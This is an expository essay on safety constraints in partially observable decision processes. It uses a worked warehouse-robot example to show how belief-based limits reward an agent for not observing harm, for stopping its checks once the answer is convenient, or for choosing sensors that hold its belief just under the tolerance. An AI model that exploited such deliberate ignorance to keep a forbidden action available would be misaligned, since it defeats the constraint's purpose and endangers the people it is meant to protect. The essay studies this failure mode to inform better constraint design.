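# When safety constraints reward an agent for not knowing about harm

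## A constrained agent that can choose whether to look

A safety constraint limits the harm that an agent may cause, or risk causing, while it pursues some other goal. Engineers usually write the limit separately from the goal. For instance, a delivery robot maximises completed deliveries subject to a cap on expected collisions. The agent seldom knows whether an action will hurt anyone, but it can often find out more before it acts, by switching on a camera, querying a database or asking a person. Some constraints discourage it from checking. If an agent may act while harm is merely possible but must stop once harm is evident, it can get more reward by not checking.

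Economists and psychologists call the corresponding behaviour in people "deliberate ignorance". *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance*, by Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues, uses the term only when someone could obtain information with little or no effort or expense and chooses not to. For an artificial agent, we can define the same choice mathematically, using a model of what the agent can see, its goals and its constraints.

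### States, observations and beliefs

The standard model of an agent that cannot see everything relevant to its decision is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce it with a robot that drives around a large office building, sometimes overshoots its turns and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. The state is the actual situation of the world, here the robot's true position. An observation is the data the agent gets from its sensors, and several states can produce the same observation. A belief is the set of probabilities the agent assigns to the possible states, given what it has observed. For example, the robot might be almost sure it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, but assign a small probability to the fifth.

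The agent revises its belief by Bayes' rule, multiplying each state's probability by the probability of the latest observation in that state, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover in a cave that initially gives a probability of 0.5 to rocks in one tunnel and has a sensor that is right 80% of the time. When the sensor reports rocks, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for a rocky tunnel and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for a clear one, so the rover's belief in rocks rises to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.10) = 0.8.

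Failing to see something is also an observation. Kaelbling and colleagues place a robot in a row of four squares, the third of which is a recognisable goal. The robot initially believes it is equally likely to be in any of the other three. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten, and does not see the goal. If it had started in the second square, it would probably have reached the goal, so not seeing it makes that starting point less likely. The robot now assigns a probability of 0.1 to being in the first square and 0.45 each to the second and fourth.

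Looking is an ordinary action in a POMDP, which has no separate category for actions that gather information. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that most actions both change the world and gather information. For example, a robot that stops to ask the way is delayed, and a robot that crashes into a wall learns that it was in a dead end. An agent therefore decides whether to look the same way it decides where to drive, by comparing expected results.

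### Reward, cost and constraint

Reward is the quantity the agent tries to maximize. Cost is a separate quantity that measures harm or the use of something scarce. A policy assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to each belief the agent may come to hold. A constraint is a condition on cost that a policy must meet before the agent may use it, no matter how much reward the policy would earn. If the designer instead subtracted cost from reward, a large enough reward would outweigh any amount of harm.

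A constrained POMDP is a POMDP with a cost for every combination of state and action and an upper limit on expected total cost. Among the policies that stay within the limit, the agent looks for the one with the highest expected total reward. Both expectations run from the initial belief, before the agent has observed anything. In the notation of Ho and colleagues the problem is

$$\max_{\pi} V_R^{\pi}(b_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_C^{\pi}(b_0) \le \hat{c},$$

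where $\pi$ is the policy, $b_0$ the initial belief, $V_R$ and $V_C$ the expected totals of reward and cost, and $\hat{c}$ the limit.

The cost in this definition is a true-state cost, which depends only on the actual state of the world and the action, not on what anyone saw or recorded. The limit is a starting budget, a single limit on the expected cost as computed before any observation. The cave rover incurs a cost of 10 if it drives through rocks and has a budget of 5. Its initial belief gives a 0.5 probability of rocks in the doubtful tunnel, so taking that tunnel has an expected cost of 5, exactly the budget. A designer can also write a belief limit, which forbids an action whenever the probability of harm under the agent's current belief is above a set level. Both rules can be described as keeping the risk of harm low, but they differ in how they treat an agent that has looked.

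### The warehouse robot

An invented numerical example illustrates the difference. A warehouse robot has to carry a parcel across a hall. It earns a reward of 10 for taking a short aisle or 4 for taking a detour. With probability 0.2 someone is working in the aisle, and driving through then counts as one unit of harm. Before setting off, the robot can use a camera that shows without error whether anyone is there. Using the camera takes no time and does not reduce the reward.

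| Action | Aisle empty (probability 0.8) | Someone in the aisle (probability 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Short aisle | reward 10, harm 0 | reward 10, harm 1 |
| Detour | reward 4, harm 0 | reward 4, harm 0 |

A robot that takes the aisle without looking causes 0.2 units of harm per trip on average. A starting budget of 0.2 permits this on every trip. A budget of 0.1 permits it on half the trips, and a robot without a camera would do best to pick those trips at random. This illustrates Ho and colleagues' general point that the best policy under a starting budget may have to randomise.

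The camera moves the robot's belief that someone is in the aisle from 0.2 to either 0 or 1. The belief becomes 0 on four in five trips and 1 on one in five, so its average is still 0.2. Checking the camera tells the robot which trips have someone in the aisle, but doesn't change how often people work there.

### What an observation is worth

Howard (1966), in *Information Value Theory*, asked how much a decision maker should pay a clairvoyant to reveal an unknown quantity. For someone who cares only about average profit, his answer was the expected profit with the revelation minus the expected profit without it. In terms of reward, the value of information is the best expected reward attainable with an observation minus the best attainable without it.

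Howard worked this out for a company that bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or its competitors' lowest bid. Its best bid yields an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its own costs would raise that to 28/96, and knowing the lowest competing bid would raise it to 54/96. The second piece of information is worth 27 times as much as the first, although the range of uncertainty is only twice as wide. Information is valuable because it improves decisions, and Howard explains that the company can do far more with the competing bid, since it can bid just below it and win whenever winning looks profitable.

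The value of information is also an average over possible answers, so a single answer can leave the agent worse off. In his 1967 sequel, *Value of Information Lotteries*, Howard calculated that the company that learns its own costs has a 7/32 chance of making less profit than it would have made in ignorance. The information is still worth buying at a low enough price. A negative value of information is a stronger condition, because the agent expects to lose by looking before it knows what it will see.

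For the warehouse robot without any constraint, the calculation is short. If it does not look, it takes the aisle and gets 10. If it looks and the aisle is empty, it takes the aisle and gets 10. If it looks and someone is there, it still takes the aisle and gets 10, since harm forms no part of its reward. The value of the camera check is therefore

$$(0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 10) - 10 = 0.$$

The robot has no reason to look or to avoid looking. Some safety constraints would give it a reason to look, but others would make the value of looking negative.

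### Why an agent might not look

An agent may leave its camera off to save power or some other limited resource. *Online Active Perception for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with Limited Budget* (2019) considers an agent that must choose the most helpful observations because sensors draw power and messages to other agents use up communication. The cost of observing can also count toward the constraint. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) includes a test problem in which an agent queries two servers to learn whether they are unloaded, loaded or down, at a cost of 2 for one server and 1 for the other. In another, checking a rock costs 1 and every other action costs 0.5. An agent that skips checks in these problems is protecting its budget, so its behaviour is not evidence that it gains from ignorance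 itself. Trimmer and colleagues call prohibitively costly information the "boring case" and set it aside.

An agent may also decline to look because the answer would not change what it does. The unconstrained robot is in this position. Trimmer and colleagues give a human example, in which Alice has decided not to hire Bob because his references showed him to be a liar, and her friend Carol offers an opinion of him. Carol is honest and has sound judgment, but nothing she could say would change the decision. Alice declines the offer because Carol might praise Bob and then take offence at his rejection. When the answer has no use, even a very small drawback to hearing it is enough reason to decline.

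The remaining motive for not looking is that the answer could take away a profitable action. Trimmer and colleagues describe two countries that are under public pressure to intervene in a war and have agreed to do so if and only if they find evidence of chemical weapons. Joint intervention is worth 30 to each of them and staying out is worth 50, so each has an incentive not to search. Even if searching is cheap, they avoid it because the result would change what they do. The warehouse robot has the same incentive under a rule that lets it use the aisle when there is only a 20% chance that a worker is there, but requires it to take the detour once it knows that someone is. Taking the picture would reduce its reward from 10 to 4 on one trip in five and gain it nothing on the other four.

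This is the only one of these motives that the constraint creates, by penalizing knowledge, and everything that follows is about it. The camera stays off whatever the motive, so a count of skipped checks cannot by itself establish that an agent is avoiding knowledge. Changing how much of the agent's budget a check uses helps to tell the motives apart. If a check uses none, an agent that was saving its budget starts to look, provided the answer is useful to it. An agent that has no use for the answer becomes indifferent, so whether it looks is arbitrary. An agent that could lose a profitable action by looking still refuses, and would even give up a little reward to keep the camera off.

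### Not observing and not inferring

An agent can stay ignorant by not collecting an observation or by failing to learn from one it has. Kaelbling and colleagues divide an agent into two parts, a state estimator that turns observations into a belief and a policy that turns the belief into an action. If the warehouse robot leaves its camera off, the estimator gets no picture. If the camera is on, the estimator may get a picture of a worker and still leave the belief at 0.2, because the software is poor at recognising people or because something in the robot's training discouraged recognition. The policy receives the same belief either way, but if the camera was on, an inspector can review the picture and find the worker the robot missed.

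Kaelbling and colleagues note that an agent using their method can seem to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state, because it calculates expected reward from its beliefs. They reply that the estimator producing those beliefs uses a correct model of the world, so the beliefs match the true probabilities and the calculated reward is the true expected reward. This reply is sound if the estimator is fixed and accurate, but it gives no protection if training also shapes the estimator, since a mistaken belief could then bring in real reward.

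Ignoring an observation is a different case, in which the agent looks, draws the correct conclusion and then acts as it would have if it hadn't looked. Trimmer and colleagues observe that for many private purposes, ignoring information works as well as not having it. For example, a statistician who knows that a variable would distort an estimate can leave it out of the analysis, and it makes no difference whether she ever saw the data. They add that the distinction becomes crucial once other people respond to whether someone has looked.

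The usual argument that free information never hurts assumes that an agent can ignore what it learns. In standard economic models, as Trimmer and colleagues explain, a person who finds some data useless can act as though the data had never arrived, so looking cannot lower the best result available. For the robot, this would mean seeing the worker and driving through the aisle anyway. Nobody wants this, but the argument requires that the robot be able to do it on the same terms as if it had never looked. Whether it can depends on the constraint. If the constraint counts average harm over all trips, a robot that looks and ignores the picture causes the same 0.2 units as one that never looked, and the constraint treats the two alike. If the constraint depends on the robot's current belief, which is 1 after seeing the worker, it forbids a drive that it would have allowed before the robot looked.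 The first question to ask about any safety constraint is therefore whether it treats an agent that looks and ignores what it saw exactly as it would have treated that agent without looking.

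## Costs that depend only on the true state

A starting budget on true-state cost treats the two agents alike, because average harm depends on where people are and where the robot drives, not on what the robot knew. So an agent under such a budget never gains by not looking, if a few conditions hold. The proof adapts two older results about agents with no constraint.

### Good's argument and Blackwell's theorem

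In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short argument that a rational agent will make any free and relevant observation before it acts. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, set out the argument and its assumptions. Good's agent maximises expected utility, which here means expected reward, and revises its belief by Bayes' rule. If it doesn't look, it has to choose one action to cover every answer it might have received. If it looks, it can choose the best action for each answer. Write $\Pr(s,y)$ for the probability that the state is $s$ and the answer is $y$, and $r(s,a)$ for the reward from action $a$ in state $s$. Then

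$$\sum_{y}\max_{a}\sum_{s}\Pr(s,y)\,r(s,a)\;\ge\;\max_{a}\sum_{y}\sum_{s}\Pr(s,y)\,r(s,a).$$

The left side is the expected reward with looking and the right side is the expected reward without it. The inequality holds because the action that is best without looking is still available after looking, whatever the answer. Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximise total net income and may set a different tax regime in each US state. It can't do worse than with one national regime, because it could choose that regime in every state.

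David Blackwell's 1953 theorem compares sources of information. Sulganik and Zilcha (1996), in *The Value of Information*, represent each source as a matrix with one row per state, giving the probability of each signal in that state. A source $P$ is more informative than a source $Q$ if $Q = PR$ for some matrix of probabilities $R$. Multiplying by $R$ adds noise. For example, an engineer could turn a perfect camera into one that is right 80% of the time by reversing its output at random on one picture in five. Blackwell's theorem states that $P$ is more informative than $Q$ if and only if every agent that maximises expected utility does at least as well with $P$, whatever it initially believes and wants. Not looking is the extreme case, in which the noise replaces every signal with the same blank one.

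The theorem also holds in the other direction: if every agent does at least as well with $P$ as with $Q$, then $Q$ must be a noisy version of $P$. So if neither of two sensors is a noisy version of the other, some agents do better with the first and others with the second. For example, a robot might do worse after swapping its camera for a microphone, though it can't do worse by adding the microphone and keeping the camera.

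Both results assume that the agent has the same actions available whatever it sees, so it can always ignore the signal. Sulganik and Zilcha show that Blackwell's theorem can fail if the feasible actions depend on the signal.

### The copying proof

Good's argument doesn't carry over directly to an agent with a budget, because it assumes the agent can choose the best action for each answer separately. Under a starting budget, all the answers share one allowance of harm, so if the robot takes a risk after one picture, it has less of that allowance left for another. The proof therefore has to compare whole plans.

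Ahmed and Salow defend Conditionality, the principle that a rational agent will make its action depend on the answer to any question whenever it can freely do so. Suppose someone will bet on heads or tails and can let the choice depend on whether it rains tomorrow. There are four plans: heads either way, tails either way, and two that switch with the weather. The two that ignore the weather are the original options, so the best of the four is at least as good as the best of the original two. The bettor doesn't have to learn whether it rained, since a computer could place the bet.

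A budget rules out some plans. The argument still holds if looking and then ignoring the answer has the same expected cost as following the corresponding plan without looking, because then either both plans are within budget or neither is.

The general proof uses Blackwell's idea of adding noise. Suppose one agent receives a signal $y$ with probability $P(y\mid s)$ in state $s$. A less informed agent receives a signal $z$ with probability $Q(z\mid s)=\sum_y P(y\mid s)R(z\mid y)$, and then takes action $a$ with probability $\sigma(a\mid z)$. The better-informed agent can copy this policy in three steps:

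1. It observes $y$.
2. It draws an artificial signal $z$ at random, with probabilities $R(z\mid y)$.
3. It takes action $a$ with probability $\sigma(a\mid z)$, just as the other agent would after a real $z$.

If $b_0(s)$ is the initial probability of state $s$, the probability that the state is $s$ and the copying agent takes action $a$ is

$$b_0(s)\sum_y P(y\mid s)\sum_z R(z\mid y)\,\sigma(a\mid z)\;=\;b_0(s)\sum_z Q(z\mid s)\,\sigma(a\mid z).$$

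The right side is the same probability for the less informed agent. Reward and true-state cost depend only on the state and the action, so both agents have the same expected reward and the same expected cost. If the original policy is within the budget, so is the copy. The better-informed agent can therefore do at least as well as the other, so the value of information can't be negative.

The same method works over many steps. The copying agent draws a new artificial signal at each step, keeps a list of these signals, and bases its actions on that list instead of its real observations. Both agents start with the same probabilities over states and respond to each situation with the same probabilities over actions, so the two processes remain identical at every step.

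The copy, which scrambles its own pictures, only establishes a minimum for what an informed agent can achieve, and no sensible designer would build it. The proof also extends beyond averages to the variance of harm and the chance of a disastrous run, because both are the same for any two agents with the same joint distribution of states and actions. A limit on either quantity, computed in advance, therefore gives an agent no reason to avoid looking.

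### The warehouse robot under two budgets

With a budget of 0.25, the warehouse robot can take the aisle on every trip without looking. This causes 0.2 units of harm on average and earns a reward of 10, the highest available. The camera can't improve on that, so looking is worth 0. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove the general condition for an unconstrained agent: information is worth nothing exactly when some action that is best before the observation remains best whatever the agent observes. Their result applies here because a budget of 0.25 never restricts the robot, and the condition is met because the aisle gives a higher reward than the detour whether or not someone is there.

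With a budget of 0.1 and no camera, the robot takes the aisle on half its trips, chosen at random, and earns 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. With a perfect camera, it takes the aisle whenever nobody is there, which is 80% of trips. These trips cause no harm, so it still has its whole budget for the other 20%, and it uses that budget to take the aisle on half of them. In total, it takes the aisle on 90% of trips and earns 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, which is 2.4 more than it earns without the camera.

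A camera that is right 80% of the time gives a result in between. It shows a clear aisle on 68% of trips (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and driving through on all of these causes 0.04 units of harm. It shows a worker on the other 32%, and a worker is really there on half of those. Driving through on all of them would cause another 0.16 units, but the robot is allowed only 0.06 more, so it drives through on three-eighths of them.

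| Robot with a budget of 0.1 | Trips through the aisle | Average harm | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No camera | 50% | 0.1 | 7 |
| Camera that is right 80% of the time | 80% | 0.1 | 8.8 |
| Perfect camera | 90% | 0.1 | 9.4 |

For any budget $B$ between 0 and 0.2, the robot earns $4+30B$ without a camera and $8.8+6B$ with a perfect one. The value of looking is the difference, $4.8-24B$. It is 4.8 when the budget allows no harm and falls to 0 at a budget of 0.2, where the budget stops restricting the robot. In this example, a tighter budget gives the robot a stronger reason to look.

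Under the budget of 0.25, the robot has no reason either to look or to avoid looking. If using the camera reduced its reward by even 0.01, the robot would leave it off and continue to hit people on one trip in five. A designer who wants the robot to look has to tighten the budget or reward looking directly.

Under the budget of 0.1, all three robots in the table cause the same average harm, so better information raises their reward without making anyone safer. The robot with the perfect camera could earn 8.8 without hurting anyone, which is more than the 7 it earned blind, but it gets another 0.6 by driving through an aisle where it can see a worker. For better information to reduce injuries, the designer has to lower the budget when installing the camera.

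### A limit on the probability of harm

Designers often want to limit the probability of harm instead of its expected amount. If they compute that probability once, at the start, the two limits are the same. Let the cost be 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] = 1\times\Pr(\text{harm}) + 0\times\Pr(\text{no harm}) = \Pr(\text{harm}).$$

The warehouse robot's cost already depends only on the true state, so for a single trip a budget of 0.1 allows a 10% chance of hurting someone. The copying proof applies unchanged.

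When an agent makes several trips, the designer has to choose whether to limit the expected number of harmful trips or the chance of at least one. For two independent trips with a 10% chance of harm each, the expected number is 0.2 and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. To limit the chance of at least one, the designer can assign a cost of 1 to the first harmful trip and 0 to later ones, and record in the state whether harm has already occurred. The cost still depends only on the true state and the action.

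This probability is an average over everything the robot might see. A belief limit applies to the probability after the robot has looked, so the proof doesn't cover it, even if the limit is set at the same number.

### What the proof assumes

Looking must be free and must leave the state unchanged. Ahmed and Salow note that Good's argument also requires that the observation not change the events that determine whether the agent's actions succeed, though it may change the agent's beliefs. If the camera's flash startled workers into the robot's path, a robot that looked and ignored the picture would be more likely to hurt someone than one that never looked. If each check used up some of the harm budget, the copying agent would have less left for its actions.

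The cost must not depend on what the agent saw or what anyone recorded. Suppose the company charged two units for hitting a worker who appeared in the picture and one unit for hitting a worker the robot never saw. Driving through on every trip would have an expected cost of 0.2 without looking and 0.4 with looking. With a budget of 0.25, a robot that looks could no longer copy the one that drives through without looking. Charges that apply only when someone detects the harm can invalidate the proof in the same way.

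The designer has to apply the limit once, in advance, and the agent has to keep to the plan it chose then. With a budget of 0.1 and a perfect camera, the best plan sometimes sends the robot down an aisle where it can see someone. The expected harm is then 1, ten times the budget. The plan meets the budget only on average over all the pictures the robot might have taken, so a rule that checked the limit again after each picture would stop the robot from entering that aisle.

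Finally, the agent's model has to be correct. Suppose the camera misses half the workers, but the robot believes it is perfect. The robot drives through whenever the picture looks clear and half the time when it shows a worker. When someone is in the aisle, it drives through three times in four, so average harm is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, although the robot thinks it is within its budget of 0.1. With the camera off, it would have stayed within budget. It could have followed the same plan with the camera on by ignoring the pictures, since that plan doesn't depend on how well the camera works, but it chose a different plan because it trusted the camera.

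### Known exceptions

Philosophers and statisticians have found cases where an agent seems right to refuse free information. These cases test the proof, because each must violate one of its assumptions.

Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions. Someone who glances at it can tell the position only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, they learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these numbers are even, so they give a probability of two-thirds to an even number, although the hand is at an odd one. At every position, they similarly favor the wrong answer. If a bet on "odd" or "even" costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins, looking leads them to buy the losing bet every time.

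The example depends on the person not knowing exactly which evidence they received. If they knew that their evidence was "52, 53 or 54", they could work out that the hand was at 53, because no other position produces that evidence. An agent in a POMDP knows which observation it has received and how probable that observation is in each state, so it can't be in the person's position. A robot that made the same mistake with a sensor reading would have an incorrect model of its sensor.

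Ahmed and Salow's other example uses the Allais paradox, a common pattern of choices that conflicts with maximising expected utility. Many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Many of them also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Suppose that, before each choice, they can learn whether the outcome falls in the 89% of cases where their two options pay the same. If it doesn't, they face the same choice both times, between a certain $1 million and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. They can't then keep both original preferences, so in at least one case they may prefer not to find out.

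This exception requires the person to choose again after learning the answer. If they could commit in advance, they could learn the answer and still carry out their original choice, with the same probability of winning each amount. The copying proof therefore applies even to someone with Allais preferences, as long as they keep to their plan.

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld ask in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008) when a rational agent would pay to avoid free information. In one of their cases, the agent has a set of possible probabilities instead of a single one and judges each option by the worst of them. An observation can widen the range of these probabilities, an effect called dilation. Grünwald and Halpern also argue, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, that such an agent can do better by ignoring information, because this avoids dilation.

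In a variation on the warehouse example, a light outside the aisle shows one colour when someone is inside and another when nobody is, but the robot doesn't know which colour means which. Before it looks at the light, it puts the probability of a worker at 0.2. After it sees either colour, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, depending on how likely each wiring is. If the robot then plans for the worst case, it has to assume that someone is there and take the detour, so it loses the use of the aisle by looking. But the plan "take the aisle whatever the colour" causes 0.2 units of expected harm under either wiring, the same as not looking. A robot that judges whole plans in advance, under a harm budget of 0.25, can adopt that plan and keep using the aisle.

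*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) defines the value of information by comparing plans made before the observation. The plans available with information include those that take the same action whatever is observed, so under this definition a rule that gives each plan a single score can't assign information a negative value.

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld also consider probabilities that add up correctly over finitely many possibilities but not over infinitely many. An agent with such probabilities may know in advance that every possible answer will move its belief in the same direction. This is impossible with a finite number of answers, because the agent's possible beliefs after looking must average out to its belief before. The warehouse camera has only two answers, so the exception doesn't affect it.

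Mistaken models are a more practical problem. *When Ignorance Is Bliss* describes a Bayesian agent that starts with a deliberately uninformative initial belief and has only a small sample. For some prediction tasks, the agent predicts worse than if it had ignored the data. An agent that trusts its model won't expect this, so it will look at the data even when it would do better to ignore them.

An agent that doubts its own reasoning may refuse information instead. Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good's argument assumes the agent is certain it will revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Without that certainty, rationality can require the agent to reject free and relevant information. A robot that expected to misread its pictures, and couldn't commit itself to ignoring them, could have a good reason to leave the camera off even under a starting budget. It would be trying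 to avoid acting on a mistake, and a more reliable estimator would remove that reason.

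## Limits on what the agent believes

The copying proof depends on the robot being able to carry out the plan it would have followed with the camera off. Under a belief limit, a robot that has just seen a worker can't carry out that plan.

### The warehouse robot under a belief limit

Suppose the designer forbids the aisle whenever the robot's belief that someone is in it exceeds a tolerance of 0.25. A robot that doesn't look has a belief of 0.2, so it takes the aisle on every trip and earns 10. A robot that makes a perfect check takes the aisle on four trips in five and the detour on the fifth, so it earns an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. Looking reduces average harm from 0.2 to 0, but it also reduces the robot's average reward by 1.2. The robot would therefore give up as much as 1.2 per trip to avoid a check that would protect everyone in the aisle.

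Under a starting budget of 0.25, which permits the same blind driving, looking was worth 0.

Now suppose the aisle is busier, so the initial probability of a worker is 0.3. This exceeds the tolerance, so without looking, the robot has to take the detour, which earns 4. With a perfect check, it earns 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 on average, so under the same rule the robot now gains 4.2 by having the camera on.

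In general, let $p$ be the initial probability of harm, $\tau$ the tolerance, $R$ the reward for the risky action and $r$ the smaller reward for the safe one. For a tolerance below 1, a perfect check is worth

$$-(R-r)\,p \quad\text{if } p\le\tau, \qquad\qquad (R-r)(1-p)\quad\text{if } p>\tau .$$

When $p$ is below the tolerance, the robot is already allowed to take the aisle, so looking can only remove that permission, whereas above the tolerance looking can only grant it. The value of looking jumps by the full difference in reward as $p$ crosses the tolerance, here from −1.5 to +4.5.

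Below the tolerance, the loss from looking grows with $p$, so the robot's incentive to avoid looking is strongest when the risk is just within the limit. This is also when the blind driving that the limit permits hurts the most people. The largest loss is $(R-r)\tau$. Lowering the tolerance from 0.25 to 0.01 reduces this loss from 1.5 to 0.06 and leaves fewer situations in which the robot may drive blind.

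### Why a mediocre camera is the least welcome

Real cameras make mistakes. Let $a$ be the probability that the picture is right, whether or not anyone is there, and let the initial probability of a worker be 0.2 again. A camera with $a=0.5$ is useless, since its pictures are no better than coin tosses. For a better one, the robot's belief after a picture that shows a worker is

$$\frac{0.2a}{0.2a+0.8(1-a)} .$$

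This is above 0.25 only if $a$ is above 4/7, or about 0.571. A less accurate camera never gives the robot enough evidence to put the aisle off limits, so the robot drives through the aisle regardless of the picture and loses nothing by looking. When $a$ is above 4/7, every picture of a worker forces a detour, and the robot loses 6 on each detour. These pictures appear on a fraction $0.8-0.6a$ of trips, so the average loss per trip is $6(0.8-0.6a)=4.8-3.6a$.

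| Accuracy of the camera | Trips on which it shows a worker | Belief after such a picture | Average harm | Value of looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 44% | 0.27 | 0.08 | −2.64 |
| 0.8 | 32% | 0.5 | 0.04 | −1.92 |
| 0.9 | 26% | 0.69 | 0.02 | −1.56 |
| 1 | 20% | 1 | 0 | −1.2 |

The loss jumps from 0 to about 2.74 just above 4/7, then falls steadily to 1.2 as the camera improves. The loss falls because a better camera raises fewer false alarms. Just above 4/7, the camera shows a worker on nearly 46% of trips, but the aisle is empty on about three-quarters of those. The robot still has to detour, because the limit requires it even when the chance of a worker is only one in four. With a perfect camera, the robot detours only when a worker is there.

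Upgrading the camera from 0.55 to 0.6 therefore gives the robot a strong reason to switch it off, although the robot had no reason to switch off the worse one. Further upgrades weaken that reason but never remove it. Of the last four cameras in the table, the robot prefers the perfect one, but it would rather use none of them.

### Looking until the answer is convenient

A robot whose probability of a worker in the aisle is above the tolerance gains by looking, but the best evidence doesn't always earn it the most reward. With an initial probability of 0.3, a single picture from a camera that is right 80% of the time brings its average reward to 7.72, compared with 8.2 for a perfect check. If pictures are free and their errors are independent, the robot can do better than the perfect check by taking pictures until those showing an empty aisle outnumber those showing a worker by one. Its probability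 of a worker is then about 0.097, which is within the tolerance, so it drives.

If the aisle is empty, the robot is certain to reach this point eventually. If someone is there, a run of mistaken pictures brings it there with probability 0.25. It therefore drives through on 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 77.5% of trips and earns 8.65, more than it would earn with a perfect camera. It also hits someone on 7.5% of trips, whereas with a perfect camera it would hit no one. Its beliefs are accurate throughout and every drive is within the limit, so the gain comes from choosing when to stop taking pictures.

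The most profitable sensor for this robot never raises a false alarm and detects only two workers in nine. When that sensor gives no alarm, the robot's belief is exactly 0.25, the highest the limit allows. This happens on 14 trips in 15, so on average the robot earns 9.6 and causes 0.23 units of harm. If the designer lets the robot choose its own sensors, the tolerance becomes a target, because the robot gains nothing from evidence that brings its belief below it.

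### When more information cannot hurt

The robot's loss is an instance of a general problem that Sulganik and Zilcha studied in economics. Their examples include a company manager who receives news about the firm's prospects and then can't trade its shares, because many countries prohibit insider trading. Good news can also give a manager more choices, if shareholders have agreed to lift certain restrictions when the firm's finances improve. In both cases, the set of permitted actions depends on the signal. Sulganik and Zilcha also mention that this set could depend on the decision maker's updated probabilities, as it does under a belief limit.

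Sulganik and Zilcha show that information isn't always safe, even when it comes with more options. Their example has two equally likely states and four actions. The decision maker either learns the state exactly or receives one of two meaningless signals.

| | Actions after the first signal | Actions after the second signal |
|---|---|---|
| Signals that reveal the state | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 |
| Meaningless signals | 2 | 4 |

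Action 2 earns a reward only in the second state, and action 4 only in the first. Someone who learns the state can use action 2 only in the first state and action 4 only in the second, so neither action ever earns them a reward. If the other actions earn nothing either, this person gets 0. After a meaningless signal, action 2 or action 4 earns a reward half the time, so the uninformed person does better despite having fewer actions after each signal.

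What matters is whether an action stays available in the situations where the less informed person would have used it. Use the notation of the copying proof, in which noise turns a fine signal $y$ into a coarse signal $z$ with probability $R(z\mid y)$. The fine signals behind $z$ are those for which this probability is above zero. Let $A_P(y)$ and $A_Q(z)$ be the sets of actions allowed after each signal. Sulganik and Zilcha's theorem states that the finer source is at least as valuable for every initial belief and every reward function if

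$$R(z\mid y)>0 \;\Rightarrow\; A_Q(z)\subseteq A_P(y).$$

In words, every action allowed after a coarse signal has to stay allowed after each of the fine signals behind it. To prove this, let $W(y,a)=\sum_s b_0(s)P(y\mid s)\,r(s,a)$ be the contribution to expected reward from taking action $a$ after $y$. Then

$$\sum_z \max_{a\in A_Q(z)}\sum_y R(z\mid y)W(y,a)\;\le\;\sum_y\sum_z R(z\mid y)\max_{a\in A_Q(z)}W(y,a)\;\le\;\sum_y\max_{a\in A_P(y)}W(y,a).$$

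The left side is the best reward with the coarse source, and the right side is the best reward with the fine one. The first inequality holds because an agent does at least as well if it can choose separately for each fine signal, as in Good's argument. The second uses the condition, which says that the agent can still choose after $y$ whatever it could choose after $z$.

The condition holds when the initial probability is 0.3. The only action allowed without looking is then the detour, which stays allowed whatever the picture shows, so the theorem guarantees that looking can't hurt. The condition fails when the initial probability is 0.2, because the robot may take the aisle without looking but not after a picture of a worker.

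The same failure is possible under any tolerance above 0 and below 1. If the initial probability of harm is positive but within the tolerance, the agent is allowed to act without checking, but a perfect check will sometimes raise its belief to 1 and so rule out the action. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the agent doesn't always lose when it fails. For example, the condition fails when the robot that starts at 0.3 replaces an 80% camera with a perfect one, because the old camera may have shown a clear picture when a worker was there. The robot still gains from the replacement if it takes only one picture.

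### Zero tolerance

A tolerance of zero satisfies the condition. The belief after a coarse signal is a weighted average of the beliefs after the fine signals behind it:

$$b_z=\sum_y \Pr(y\mid z)\,b_y .$$

Probabilities can't be negative, so an average of them is zero only if each one with positive weight is zero. If the agent is certain after the coarse signal that an action is harmless, it would also be certain after every fine signal consistent with it. An agent with zero tolerance therefore never loses a permission by observing the fine signal. Zero tolerance also permits the same plans as a starting budget of zero, since average harm is zero only if there is no harm after any observation.

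A perfect check is therefore worth +4.8 to the warehouse robot, the same as under that budget. But an imperfect camera is worth nothing to a robot with zero tolerance. If the camera is right 999 times in 1,000, there is still a probability of about 1 in 4,000 that someone is in an aisle that looks clear, so the robot has to take the detour. Zero tolerance removes the gain from ignorance, but no sensor is perfect in most real settings, so it would also forbid any action that could conceivably do harm.

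Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues (2017), in *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs*, study a rule of this type. Their agent maximises its expected payoff, but every possible outcome, however unlikely, must reach a minimum payoff. They prove that the best payoff an agent can guarantee from any point on depends only on which states it believes are possible, not on how probable it believes they are. An accurate observation can rule out some of these states but can't add new ones, so a guarantee that held before the observation still holds after it.

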